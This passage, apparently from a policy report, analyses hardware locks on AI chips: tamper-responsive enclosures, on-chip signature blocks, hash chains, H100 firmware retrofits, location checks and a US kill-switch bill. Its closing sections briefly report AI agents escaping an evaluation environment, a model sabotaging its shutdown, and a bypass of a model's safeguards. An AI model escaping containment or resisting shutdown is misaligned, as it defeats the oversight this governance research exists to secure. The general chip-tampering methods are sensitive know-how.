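Attackers differ in how much they can spend and whether they mind getting caught. A commercial owner would try hard to avoid getting caught. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a company would involve only a few trusted employees in tampering, because any of them might report it. The company would look for firmware flaws that it could plausibly deny knowing about, or alter a small number of chips and report them as lost. But larger conspiracies do happen. At Volkswagen, dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to cheat emissions tests.

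Petrie's scattered security blocks are designed mainly to defend against a secret project with $1 billion and skilled hardware engineers but no state backing. The aim is to prevent anyone from using 10,000 or more chips without permission.

A state with its own chip engineers is the hardest opponent to resist, partly because it may not care whether its tampering is discovered. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a secret state operation might involve hundreds of people, while open defiance could involve thousands of experts. The state may also have helped to design or manufacture the chips and could have planted a weakness years earlier.

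These attackers could look for mistakes in the lock's logic, disturb a chip so that a check gives the wrong answer, alter its circuits, or steal the signing keys. O'Gara and colleagues note that the equipment for physical attacks is getting cheaper, so a chip sold in 2027 has to withstand the tools available in 2032. In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on commercial confidential-computing hardware, which is supposed to keep data private even from the machine's owner.

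### One guarded processor in a sealed enclosure

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing the AI chip, its memory and a small secure processor in a tamper-responsive enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the secure processor, which can cut the chip off if it has no valid licence. A conductive mesh surrounds the contents, and sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties. If someone breaks through the mesh, the readings change and set off the enclosure's tamper response.

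Deleting secrets is a good response to tampering if the attacker wants to steal data or forge reports about how the chip was used. It does little to protect an off switch, because a processor that only checks signatures needs no secret keys, and an attacker who removed it would still have a working AI chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore argue that a lock on future use must permanently disable the AI chip before anyone can bypass the processor. Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the AI chip, which would not require a new chip design. Alternatively, designers could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip. These are tiny connections that a high voltage permanently closes, which would stop the chip from working.

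The enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences on one boundary. It can also protect the clock that a signed week number depends on, and the sensors' battery could power that clock. But in the 2024 design, losing battery power also triggers the self-destruct, so an owner could lose a chip by letting its battery run down in storage.

The main weakness is that a single flaw in the processor or the wall could let the chip run without signatures. Having three processors from different makers vote on each decision would protect against a flaw in one processor, but not a flaw in the wall. A thief could also divert AI chips from the supply chain before the processors were added, unless each chip worked only with its own processor. A large enclosure around many chips is easier to design, but an attacker who opened it would have access to all of them.

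Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The 2024 report called it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, but found the cost per device hard to estimate.

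Those devices also produce much less heat than an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a copper wall two centimetres thick would make a 700-watt chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Newer chips use up to 1,200 watts. Liquid cooling could carry the heat away, but each pipe needs an opening in the wall.

Enclosing the chips also complicates repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If each chip had its own enclosure, staff could replace a faulty chip and its enclosure together. An enclosure around a whole rack would need spare chips inside, because nobody could open it to make repairs.

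False alarms would destroy some chips too. If one enclosure in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, which its owner could probably tolerate. It would be far worse if an attacker could trigger the alarm remotely and destroy chips that a missing signature would only pause. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore keeps the alarm completely separate from the secure processor.

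### Thousands of locks on the chip itself

Petrie's alternative relies on thousands of security blocks built into the chip. An attacker has to defeat nearly all of them, whereas normally a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 blocks one at a time, and each alteration has a 1% chance of ruining the chip. The chip's chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With a 0.1% risk per alteration, 37% of chips would survive, but the work would still be slow. If each alteration took ten minutes, one machine would need about a week per chip, and unlocking 10,000 chips in a year would take about 190 machines even if no chips were ruined.

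Petrie suggests several ways to make tampering harder. The security circuits could sit right beside the logic they control, so that a slip by an attacker would break the chip. They could also run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance would not affect them all. The most advanced chips also have features too small for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve. None of this requires an enclosure, though a manufacturer could add one.

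Because the thousands of blocks are identical, they share any design mistake. If someone found a sequence of messages that wrongly opened one block, it would open every block on every chip, without the attacker touching the hardware. Someone might also find useful work that the chip can do without the locked parts. Petrie proposes inspecting the layout and making sure that several blocks control every path through the chip.

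Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against disturbances and leaked secrets takes up considerable space. Protection against leaks matters less in Petrie's main design because its blocks contain only public keys. The objection about disturbances is stronger, but there is room for larger blocks. Even 10,000 blocks of 120,000 transistors each would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors.

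Both defences are still largely untested. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack.

### How strong the lock has to be

A pause meant to cut computing power by 90–99% can work even if some chips are unlocked. The table below is based on a one-year pause and the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It uses the chip speed from the LessWrong estimate for Claude Mythos and Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4.

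| Unlocked H100-equivalents | Share of the world total | Training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year | Copies of a trillion-parameter model they could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 400 |
| 200,000 | 1% | 10 | 8,000 |
| 2 million | 10% | 100 | 80,000 |

A university laboratory that unlocked one chip would not affect a pause. A group with 10,000 unlocked chips would hardly change the worldwide total, but in two years it could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's. That would not put it ahead of the developers of 2026. The greater danger is that it could run hundreds of copies of an existing dangerous model. Petrie's threshold of 10,000 chips therefore seems about right, and perhaps a little generous.

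The cost of unlocking each further chip matters more than the cost of unlocking the first. Suppose the $1 billion project spends half its money finding a method. If the method costs $50,000 per chip, the other half will unlock 10,000 chips. If it costs $50 per chip, the same money will unlock ten million, or about half the world's total. If the method is software, unlocking each further chip costs almost nothing, and whoever finds the method can give it to everyone else.

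One version of the enclosure needs no battery, because the chip derives a secret key from the enclosure's electrical properties and uses it to decrypt its firmware. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy of the firmware could use it on every opened chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The attacker would still have to open each enclosure, but would no longer need the key.

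Using a different lock on each model of chip would limit the damage from any one method of tampering. But a 90% cut would require that no model account for more than a tenth of the world's computing power, which is unlikely in a market with a few dominant products. Mixing different kinds of block on the same chip, as Petrie suggests, avoids this problem.

An attacker could also find a method years before a pause and keep it secret, since nobody would notice anything wrong while the signatures were arriving normally. Manufacturers could pay independent teams to attack each new chip and offer rewards for reporting flaws. Frequent replacement also helps, because each new generation of chips can fix the flaws of the last. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at around three years. A flaw discovered during a pause would be harder to fix, because the owners of the affected chips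 would have no reason to install a repair.

### Seals and inspectors

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof. Breaking the lock should cost companies and private groups more than obeying the rules, and tampering by states should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, surveillance and environmental samples. Ansari reasons that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one.

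Inspecting chips for broken seals would work well against a state secretly preparing to unlock them. If inspectors found 500 opened chips in normal times, other governments could respond before the state had unlocked enough to matter. Seals are also cheaper than self-destruct devices and cannot destroy a chip by mistake. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be hard to do this undetected on a large share of a data centre's chips.

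Evidence of tampering is much less useful once a state has decided to defy a pause openly. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking a chip's past use, but not for guaranteeing its future use. A state that broke all the seals during a pause would leave plenty of evidence, but its chips would still be running. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

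A global pause needs chips with strong physical resistance as well as seals. If a state's laboratory needed a week to unlock each chip, inspectors and other governments would have time to act, but if an easy method worked on every chip, inspectors could only report that the pause had failed. The chips may also need to destroy themselves when tampered with, depending on how long they could resist otherwise, which nobody has measured.

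A weakness planted during a chip's design or manufacture would leave no broken seal. Ansari considers states more likely to pose a serious threat this way than by attacking individual chips, because one planted weakness could affect a whole production run. Inspectors could compare sample chips with a published design, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes become harder to find as chips grow more complex.

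### Keys that nobody can replace

A mathematical discovery that let someone forge signatures could be the easiest way to unlock every chip. The main blocks in Petrie's design check signatures with ECDSA, a widely used system based on elliptic curves. The public keys are part of the circuit, so an owner cannot replace them, but nobody can correct a mistake either.

If someone learned to calculate an ECDSA private key from the public one, they could work out all three signing bodies' private keys and sign a new authorization every week, without needing a laboratory. If they published the keys, chip owners anywhere in the world could unlock their chips. Requiring three signatures protects against the theft of one key, but it would not prevent this attack because all three signatures rely on the same mathematics.

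Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies did not name the algorithms and will not publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute, NIST. These are algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, which could in principle break both RSA and ECDSA.

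Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had supported the US government's call to adopt those standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them in the first half of 2027. Companies can do much of this by installing new software, but the owner of a chip with an obsolete signature checker built into its circuits would have to replace the chip.

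The announcement shows how risky it would be to build a worldwide lock on any single algorithm, though it doesn't show that ECDSA is one of the weak ones. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes to an Nvidia chip take about three years. If designers chose an algorithm at the end of 2026 and the first chips went on sale three years later, the algorithm would have to stay secure until the end of 2034 to protect those chips for five years. Chips from later production runs would need it to stay secure for longer.

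A firmware lock or the guarded processor could change its algorithm through an update. Petrie and colleagues would require k of n parties to sign each update, but anyone who could forge those signatures could install an update that removed the lock. The chip also has to check each update with an algorithm it already has, and in secure boot the first check is usually built permanently into the hardware. Replaceable algorithms therefore still depend on at least one that has to last as long as the chip.

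### Locks that use several kinds of mathematics

Petrie's mix of blocks would include some that can withstand quantum computers. A mix is safer than replacing ECDSA with a post-quantum algorithm, because experts have had less time to look for flaws in the newer algorithms. The chip must require every kind of signature, so that an attacker would have to break both ECDSA and the post-quantum algorithm rather than only the weaker of the two.

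Some of Petrie's other blocks do not suit Buterin's proposal because they share secret numbers with the authorizer instead of using public-key cryptography. Each block needs its own secret, and so its own licence, while Buterin wants one authorization that works on every chip. If every chip contained the same secret, an attacker who read it from one could unlock them all. A lock that accepts the same authorization on every chip can therefore store only public information on the chip.

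A hash chain would do this without elliptic curves. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described the idea in 1981 as a way to protect passwords. Here is how a signing body could use it for ten years of weekly authorizations:

1. The body chooses a secret random number and hashes it. It then hashes the result, and continues until it has done this 520 times.
2. The manufacturer builds the final hash into every chip.
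3. In week 1, the body publishes the hash before the final one. The chip hashes it once and checks that the result matches the hash in its circuits.
4. In week 2, the body publishes the hash before that, which the chip hashes twice, and so on.

Nobody can work out next week's number from this week's, because that would require reversing the hash function. With a common hash function, each body's authorization is 32 bytes long, so authorizations from three bodies total 96 bytes. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards also relies entirely on hash functions, so the weaknesses announced in December presumably do not affect the functions it uses.

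The hash chain can only authorize a fixed sequence of weeks, so it cannot be used to sign a chip's nonce or a firmware update. It also works best with a trusted clock, because the first number published after a pause lets anyone calculate the numbers for the weeks that the bodies skipped. A chip without a clock might accept those numbers, and its owner could save them to keep the chip running during the next pause.

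Mixed locks would take up more space on the chip, but probably not too much. If a post-quantum block needed ten times as many transistors as Petrie's main block, 1,000 of them would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors, and 10,000 would use 5%. The bigger drawback may be lower reliability, because if each of the three bodies had to sign with two algorithms, the chips would need six signatures every week instead of three.

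## How close existing chips are, and whether they can be retrofitted

No manufacturer appears to sell an AI chip that needs outside signatures to keep running. But data-centre chips already contain many of the necessary parts, because companies that rent out computing power want proof that nobody has tampered with it. The best-documented example is Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022.

### What the H100 has

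According to Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes, a security component checks the H100's firmware before the chip can start. It also blocks a return to older firmware and can cancel a signing key that Nvidia no longer trusts. Blocking older firmware requires memory that the owner cannot change, to record the oldest version the chip may run. Petrie infers that the H100 has the kind of memory a licence check needs, though how much of it is free is unclear.

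Nvidia also fuses keys into each H100 at the factory, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites. The chip can sign a report on its firmware, a process called attestation. A remote computer can then check whether the chip is genuine and which firmware it is running.

| What a lock needs | What the H100 has | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Yes | Protection against physical attack |
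| Rollback protection | Yes | Nothing obvious |
| Chip identity | Keys fused in at the factory | Nothing, and a global signature needs no identity |
| Attestation | Yes | The report may leave out the oldest version allowed |
| Protected memory | Enough for rollback protection | Room to record weekly signatures |
| Trusted time | Probably several clocks | A clock that the owner cannot stop or slow down |
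| A check that can stop computing | At start-up only | A check that continues while the chip runs |

The last and biggest gap is that an H100 checks its firmware only when it starts, then runs for as long as its owner likes. In December 2025, Nvidia stated that its GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip it makes) have no kill switches. New firmware could add a continuing check, since the H100 already has counters that measure its activity.

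Without a trusted clock, an H100 could not safely rely on signed week numbers, and signatures that each chip uses once might fill its protected memory. A signed hash tree of all the chips' nonces needs neither the clock nor the memory, so it may suit existing chips best, although every data centre would have to send data out each week.

The chip is vulnerable to physical attack whichever signature it uses. Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers who share hardware. Ansari quotes RAND's warning that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

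Ansari also notes that the H100's protected computing mode could not yet cover work spread over several chips. This is a serious problem for verifying a whole training run, but it matters less for a lock, because each chip only has to check its own permission.

### Newer chips and other makers

Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two Nvidia generations after the H100's, are easier to check remotely because Nvidia offers their owners attestation through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service. The service also monitors the H100's generation, Hopper, but without attestation. An inspector could still use the H100's own signed reports, but would need different software.

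There is less evidence about other makers' chips. CNAS wrote in January 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the necessary features, and that moderate effort could probably close the gaps. This assessment covers the companies' chips in general, including those in phones and ordinary computers. According to Ansari, AMD's best-known protection for cloud customers is of limited help because its attestation is mainly on the central processor, not the AI chip. Google checks its data-centre chips remotely, which implies at least some form of attestation. It is unclear whether AMD's and Google's AI chips, or the H100, have spare protected memory.

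### Products that do part of the job

Several products already restrict or monitor processors after sale. Ansari reports that RAND compared Intel On Demand to RAND's proposal for slowing unlicensed chips to 1% of their normal speed. But Intel's licence covers only extra functions, so a customer without one still has a working processor and little reason to attack it with laboratory equipment.

In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some gaming cards could mine Ethereum's cryptocurrency, because miners were buying cards meant for gamers. The limiter had to distinguish mining from a card's other work. Petrie expects a licence check to be simpler because it doesn't have to identify what kind of work the chip is doing. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver, the software that connects a card to its computer, that removed the limit from one model. A chipmaker that accidentally signed firmware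 without the licence check could unlock far more valuable hardware.

Fleet Intelligence comes closer to what inspectors would need. Each chip signs measurements of its firmware and settings, and a small program on the host computer collects them. Nvidia's servers compare the measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand, and return a pass or a fail. Nvidia announced the service as optional in December 2025, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported its general release in May.

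On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The providers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* links the requirement to US rules on remote access to AI chips, in force since 19 November.

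The service covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far. If each is equivalent to 1–2.5 H100s, that is 0.5–1.2% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The service cannot stop these GPUs, because its program only reads data and a chip keeps working if its owner removes the program. Stopping them would require firmware that blocks computation without a recent pass, and Nvidia would then hold the power that Buterin wants to divide among three bodies.

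Sentry, which Nvidia announced in September 2026, can stop AI agents but not chips. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running programs. Sentry quarantines agents within milliseconds if they cross security boundaries (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). The organisation that uses the agents sets those boundaries (Kitson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces new safety platform for autonomous AI agents*).

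Sentry's design resembles the guarded processor that Petrie and colleagues would seal in an enclosure with each AI chip. It runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic. Nvidia (2026) says that in its Vera Rubin systems, this processor sits on the only path between the agents' computer and the AI model, so agents cannot bypass it. Nvidia is therefore already building independent processors that can block traffic at full network speed. But Sentry protects owners from their own software, while a lock must work against the owner, who controls Sentry's settings and can open the machine.

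### The dispute over chip tracking

Checking a chip's location is easier than locking the chip, but US politicians and the chip industry disagree about even that. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for advanced AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

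Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster also has an interest in chip tracking being seen as feasible, since he is trying to pass the bill.

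The engineering supports him, at least for owners who cooperate. Ansari describes a method in which servers at known locations send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Less than three weeks after Foster's account appeared, Nvidia decided to require location checks from foreign cloud providers, which also makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has shown that such checks work on a large scale against owners who want to hide where their chips are.

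Tracking chips is still much easier than locking them. A tracked chip has to reply truthfully now and then, and an owner who blocks the reply attracts attention but keeps a working chip. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, which would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. That would be closer to Buterin's lock, though a check only at connection would not stop a chip that was already running.

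### How long a lock would take to build

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a firmware prototype of the lock in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, the lock could within 12 months be on both new chips and chips already sold. Petrie called the development times rough, because chipmakers do not publish the details needed for a better estimate.

Secure hardware takes longer. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build a security module that could resist serious attacks. Ansari says the same researchers estimated that chips with the module would take another four years to become widespread. If a company started in January 2027, locked chips would first arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

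These estimates count from when the work begins, and no chipmaker seems to have started. More than two years after Petrie's and CNAS's estimates, the visible progress is in monitoring. Fleet Intelligence has put attestation into regular use, and Sentry has put an independent guard on the network, but neither makes a chip need a licence to run.

Ansari's ratings from April 2026 reflect this. The scale has four levels:

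- "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or are in use.
- "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research.
- Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype.
- "Speculative" mechanisms are ideas without a clear path to a product.

Commercial attestation is near-term. Hardware off-switches require R&D, as does attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips. Ansari rates shared control by several parties as speculative. That rating covers joint approval of training runs, including operating licences that several governments would have to sign.

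That assessment seems too pessimistic about the signatures. ICANN's key ceremonies and drand's random-number service show that organisations in different countries can run a joint signing system for years. Ansari's open questions include who would choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, what happens if one does not respond, and how long their approval would delay a training run. Buterin's proposal answers the last two: a missing signature stops the chips, and nobody has to wait for approval to start a run because the bodies sign every week whatever the chips are doing. How to choose the signatories and manage their keys remains open, and nobody has connected such a system to an AI chip.

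### What a firmware retrofit requires

A retrofit would add the licence check to chips that owners already have. Suppose these chips run firmware version 12, and version 13 contains the lock:

1. The chipmaker writes version 13, puts the three bodies' public keys in it and signs it.
2. Each owner installs it.
3. Each chip permanently raises the oldest version it will accept to 13. Without this step, an owner could reinstall version 12 the next day.
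4. Each chip signs a report that states its current version and the oldest version it will accept, and the owner sends the report to an inspector. The report also contains a nonce from the inspector.

The first step requires the chipmaker's cooperation, because secure boot rejects firmware from anyone else. Neither the signing bodies nor a government could add the lock to Nvidia's chips without Nvidia's help, and every other maker would have to write and sign a version for its own chips. Petrie suggests that independent auditors check the result, because a chipmaker might care more about low costs and satisfied customers than about a strong lock.

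The second step needs the owner's consent or a legal order. If governments could not compel owners to update, Petrie suggests offering incentives, such as making the lock a condition of keeping a warranty or of keeping favourable treatment when applying to buy more chips under US export controls. This could persuade a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but not a smuggler, or a military that had all the chips it needed and expected a pause, so the owners who matter most would still have unlocked chips.

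The fourth step depends on what the chip can report. Petrie was unsure whether existing reports include the oldest firmware version allowed, but thought the maker could add it. Fleet Intelligence already compares the firmware on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips with Nvidia's reference values every day, so much of what is needed to check a retrofit on those chips exists. Unregistered chips would not appear in any report.

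Mistakes would be hard to undo. Suppose Nvidia later signed a version 14 with a flaw that let owners skip the licence check. Any chip that accepted version 13 or later could install version 14 and keep it. Nvidia could fix the flaw in version 15, but owners who wanted to skip the check would refuse the update. Every version therefore needs thorough testing before the maker signs it.

A retrofit could also let the three bodies practise. For the first year, version 13 could record missing signatures without stopping the chip while the bodies corrected their mistakes. Petrie would use the same licence format for firmware and hardware locks, so the approval process could stay the same when better chips arrived. This would also work for Buterin's signatures if both generations of chip could use the same kind.

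A firmware lock is still vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These difficulties might stop most commercial owners, but would probably at most delay a state.

### How long until most chips have the lock

Without a retrofit, the lock would spread only as fast as new chips outnumbered old ones. Suppose that from a certain date every new chip has it, that no old chip leaves service, and that the world's total AI computing power doubles every D months. After t months, the total is 2^(t/D) times its original size. The unlocked chips still provide the original amount, so the locked share is:

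1 − 2^(−t/D)

If the total doubles every ten months, the locked share is 50% after ten months, 75% after 20, 87.5% after 30, 90% after about 33 and 99% after about 66. Epoch AI estimates that the total triples each year, which means it doubles about every 7.6 months, so the locked share would rise faster.

| Growth in total computing power | Doubling time | 90% locked | 99% locked |
|---|---|---|---|
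| 3 times a year | 7.6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 2.5 times a year | 9.1 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 2.3 times a year | 10 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 1.5 times a year | 20.5 months | 68 months | 136 months |

The CNAS researchers allowed four years for locked chips to become widespread, which is close to the time needed for 99% coverage at the fastest growth rate. If the AI industry's growth slowed to 50% a year, 99% coverage would take more than 11 years.

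The locked share would rise faster if owners retired old chips. If they scrapped every chip after three years, roughly the working life that O'Gara and colleagues give, the last unlocked chip would be gone after 36 months. At the fastest growth rate, the locked share would then reach 99% after about 34 months instead of 50. But anyone who feared a pause would value an unlocked chip more than a similar locked one, so some owners would keep theirs for longer.

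If a rush to buy unlocked chips before the deadline raised the unlocked stock by 20%, and total growth then returned to its earlier path, 90% and 99% coverage would each come only about two months later.

A maker that stayed outside the scheme would be a bigger problem. If 5% of new computing power came from factories that did not install the lock, reaching 90% coverage would take 32 months instead of 25 at the fastest growth rate. The locked share could never rise above 95%, so the signing bodies could not cut computing power by 99%, however long they waited.

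The percentages also don't show how much computing power would remain during a pause. If nobody retires or retrofits old chips, every chip that existed when the lock was introduced could keep running. At the end of 2026 that would be about 60 million H100-equivalents. If the stock keeps tripling each year, it would be about 180 million at the end of 2027 and about 310 million in mid-2028, the earliest date for the hardware lock if work began in January 2027. A lock introduced at the end of 2027 would cover 90% of the total by early 2030, but the 180 million H100-equivalents without it would be enough for about 700 clusters the size of the one that trained GPT-6 Astra.

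The strongest reason to attempt a retrofit, despite its weaker security, is that it would bring more computing power under the bodies' control sooner. If owners of half the existing computing power accepted the new firmware at the start, both targets would be reached one doubling time sooner, after about 18 and 43 months at the fastest growth rate. The computing power left running in a pause would also fall by half. If owners of 90% accepted it, the bodies could make a 90% cut immediately, without waiting for new chips.

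## A single global switch compared with finer controls

Even if every AI chip had Buterin's lock, the signing bodies could use it only to stop all the chips at once. Most other proposals are more selective. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five limit the connections between chips, four require approval before a training run, and four include some form of kill switch.

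### Controls built into the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes chip rules that apply to every owner equally and predictably from discretionary powers that let an authority restrict particular owners more or less as it likes.

Licensing chips individually lets an authority decide case by case which ones keep running. To use this power against a company that has broken the rules, the authority has to know which chips the company is using. A company that rents computing power from several cloud providers may not own any chips, and the ones it uses today may serve another customer tomorrow.

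A location lock is less precise. The chip runs only if it gets a quick reply from an approved server nearby, so whoever controls the server can shut down the chips in that region. If the chips do not send an ID when they contact the server, its operator cannot shut down only one owner's chips.

Once in place, limits on the links between chips work without further decisions. Suppose chips are installed in fixed groups of 256, with fast links within each group but a connection of only one gigabit per second to the outside. Several groups could still train one model together, but they would have to exchange about as much data as the model contains each time they combined their results. For a trillion-parameter model of two terabytes, each exchange would take about 4.4 hours, so a run with 100,000 exchanges would take about 50 years.

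The link limit would fail if developers learned to train with far fewer exchanges. With only 200 exchanges, the transfers would take 37 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that make limits on computing harder to maintain. Link limits also do little to stop people from running a finished model, since one group of 256 H100s has enough memory for ten copies of it.

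Another option is to require approval for particular training runs. The chips would not start a large run unless several governments had signed a permission for it. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, an authority could also license an audited developer to carry out a whole class of runs. Approval lets governments examine a project before it becomes dangerous, but they have to recognise the danger from a plan, and the chips have to detect a large training run even if the developer disguises it.

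### FlexHEG and its changeable rules

The most versatile proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed from an idea by David Dalrymple. A "guarantee processor" is sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. Besides checking a licence, it examines the data and instructions that pass through and can block work that breaks a set of rules. The rules are software, so the authorities in charge can update them.

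To enforce a cap on training runs, the guarantee processors have to add up work that is spread over thousands of chips. Each processor attaches a receipt to the results it passes on, recording how many operations went into them. Suppose chip A performs 10 operations and sends the result to chips B and C, which each perform 5 more. B and C both issue receipts for 15. If chip D combines their results, the correct total is 20, not 30, because both receipts include A's 10 operations. The receipts therefore also have to record where the operations took place. If the next step would exceed the cap, the processor blocks it.

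An owner might cheat by doing some of the work on other machines and bringing in the results disguised as training data. The FlexHEG report treats this as an open but probably solvable problem.

A harder problem is that rules have to describe the danger in terms a chip can measure. Aarne and Petrie give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which defenders and attackers do in the same way. A chip can count operations, but it can't reliably determine how people will use the results.

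In Aarne and Petrie's basic FlexHEG design, a small group of major states or blocs controls the rules, and all of them must sign any change. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then locks until its owner installs a newer version. If the group cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones. This expiry therefore works as a heartbeat licence, but with a much longer interval than the one week in Buterin's proposal.

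### A US bill to shut down models

A legal order does not require a special chip. In July 2026, US House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that they introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, suspend particular users, or shut the model down entirely. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act in proportion to the danger. The department would also consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. For example, a hospital might lose its newest AI model but keep the previous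 one.

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If it refused, it could be fined up to $20 million a day. Over 90 days, the fines could reach $1.8 billion, while renting 250,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour would cost about $1.1 billion. The fine is large enough to matter, but a company that expected its model to give it a decisive lead might still pay it.

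The bill is much less useful against a model that is still in training. It covers companies that offer others an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. This leaves out armed forces, which do not sell AI services, and any laboratory that has not yet released a product. The department could change these definitions by regulation, but the bill does not mention a power to stop training.

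The department would also have to find that an incident had already occurred. The bill's examples include a model that sabotages its own shutdown, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Structured tests in a controlled environment do not count. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident occurred during an internal evaluation, so the company might have claimed this exception, though it would have struggled to argue that the environment was controlled after the agents had escaped from it.

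A selective order can also affect more people than intended if no one can tell who belongs to the targeted group. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

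Lieu told CNBC in an August interview that he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of 2026. His office published the interview as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

### A treaty based on monitored buildings

Governments can also control chips by gathering them in buildings that inspectors watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of this kind, led by the United States and China. Under it, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies.

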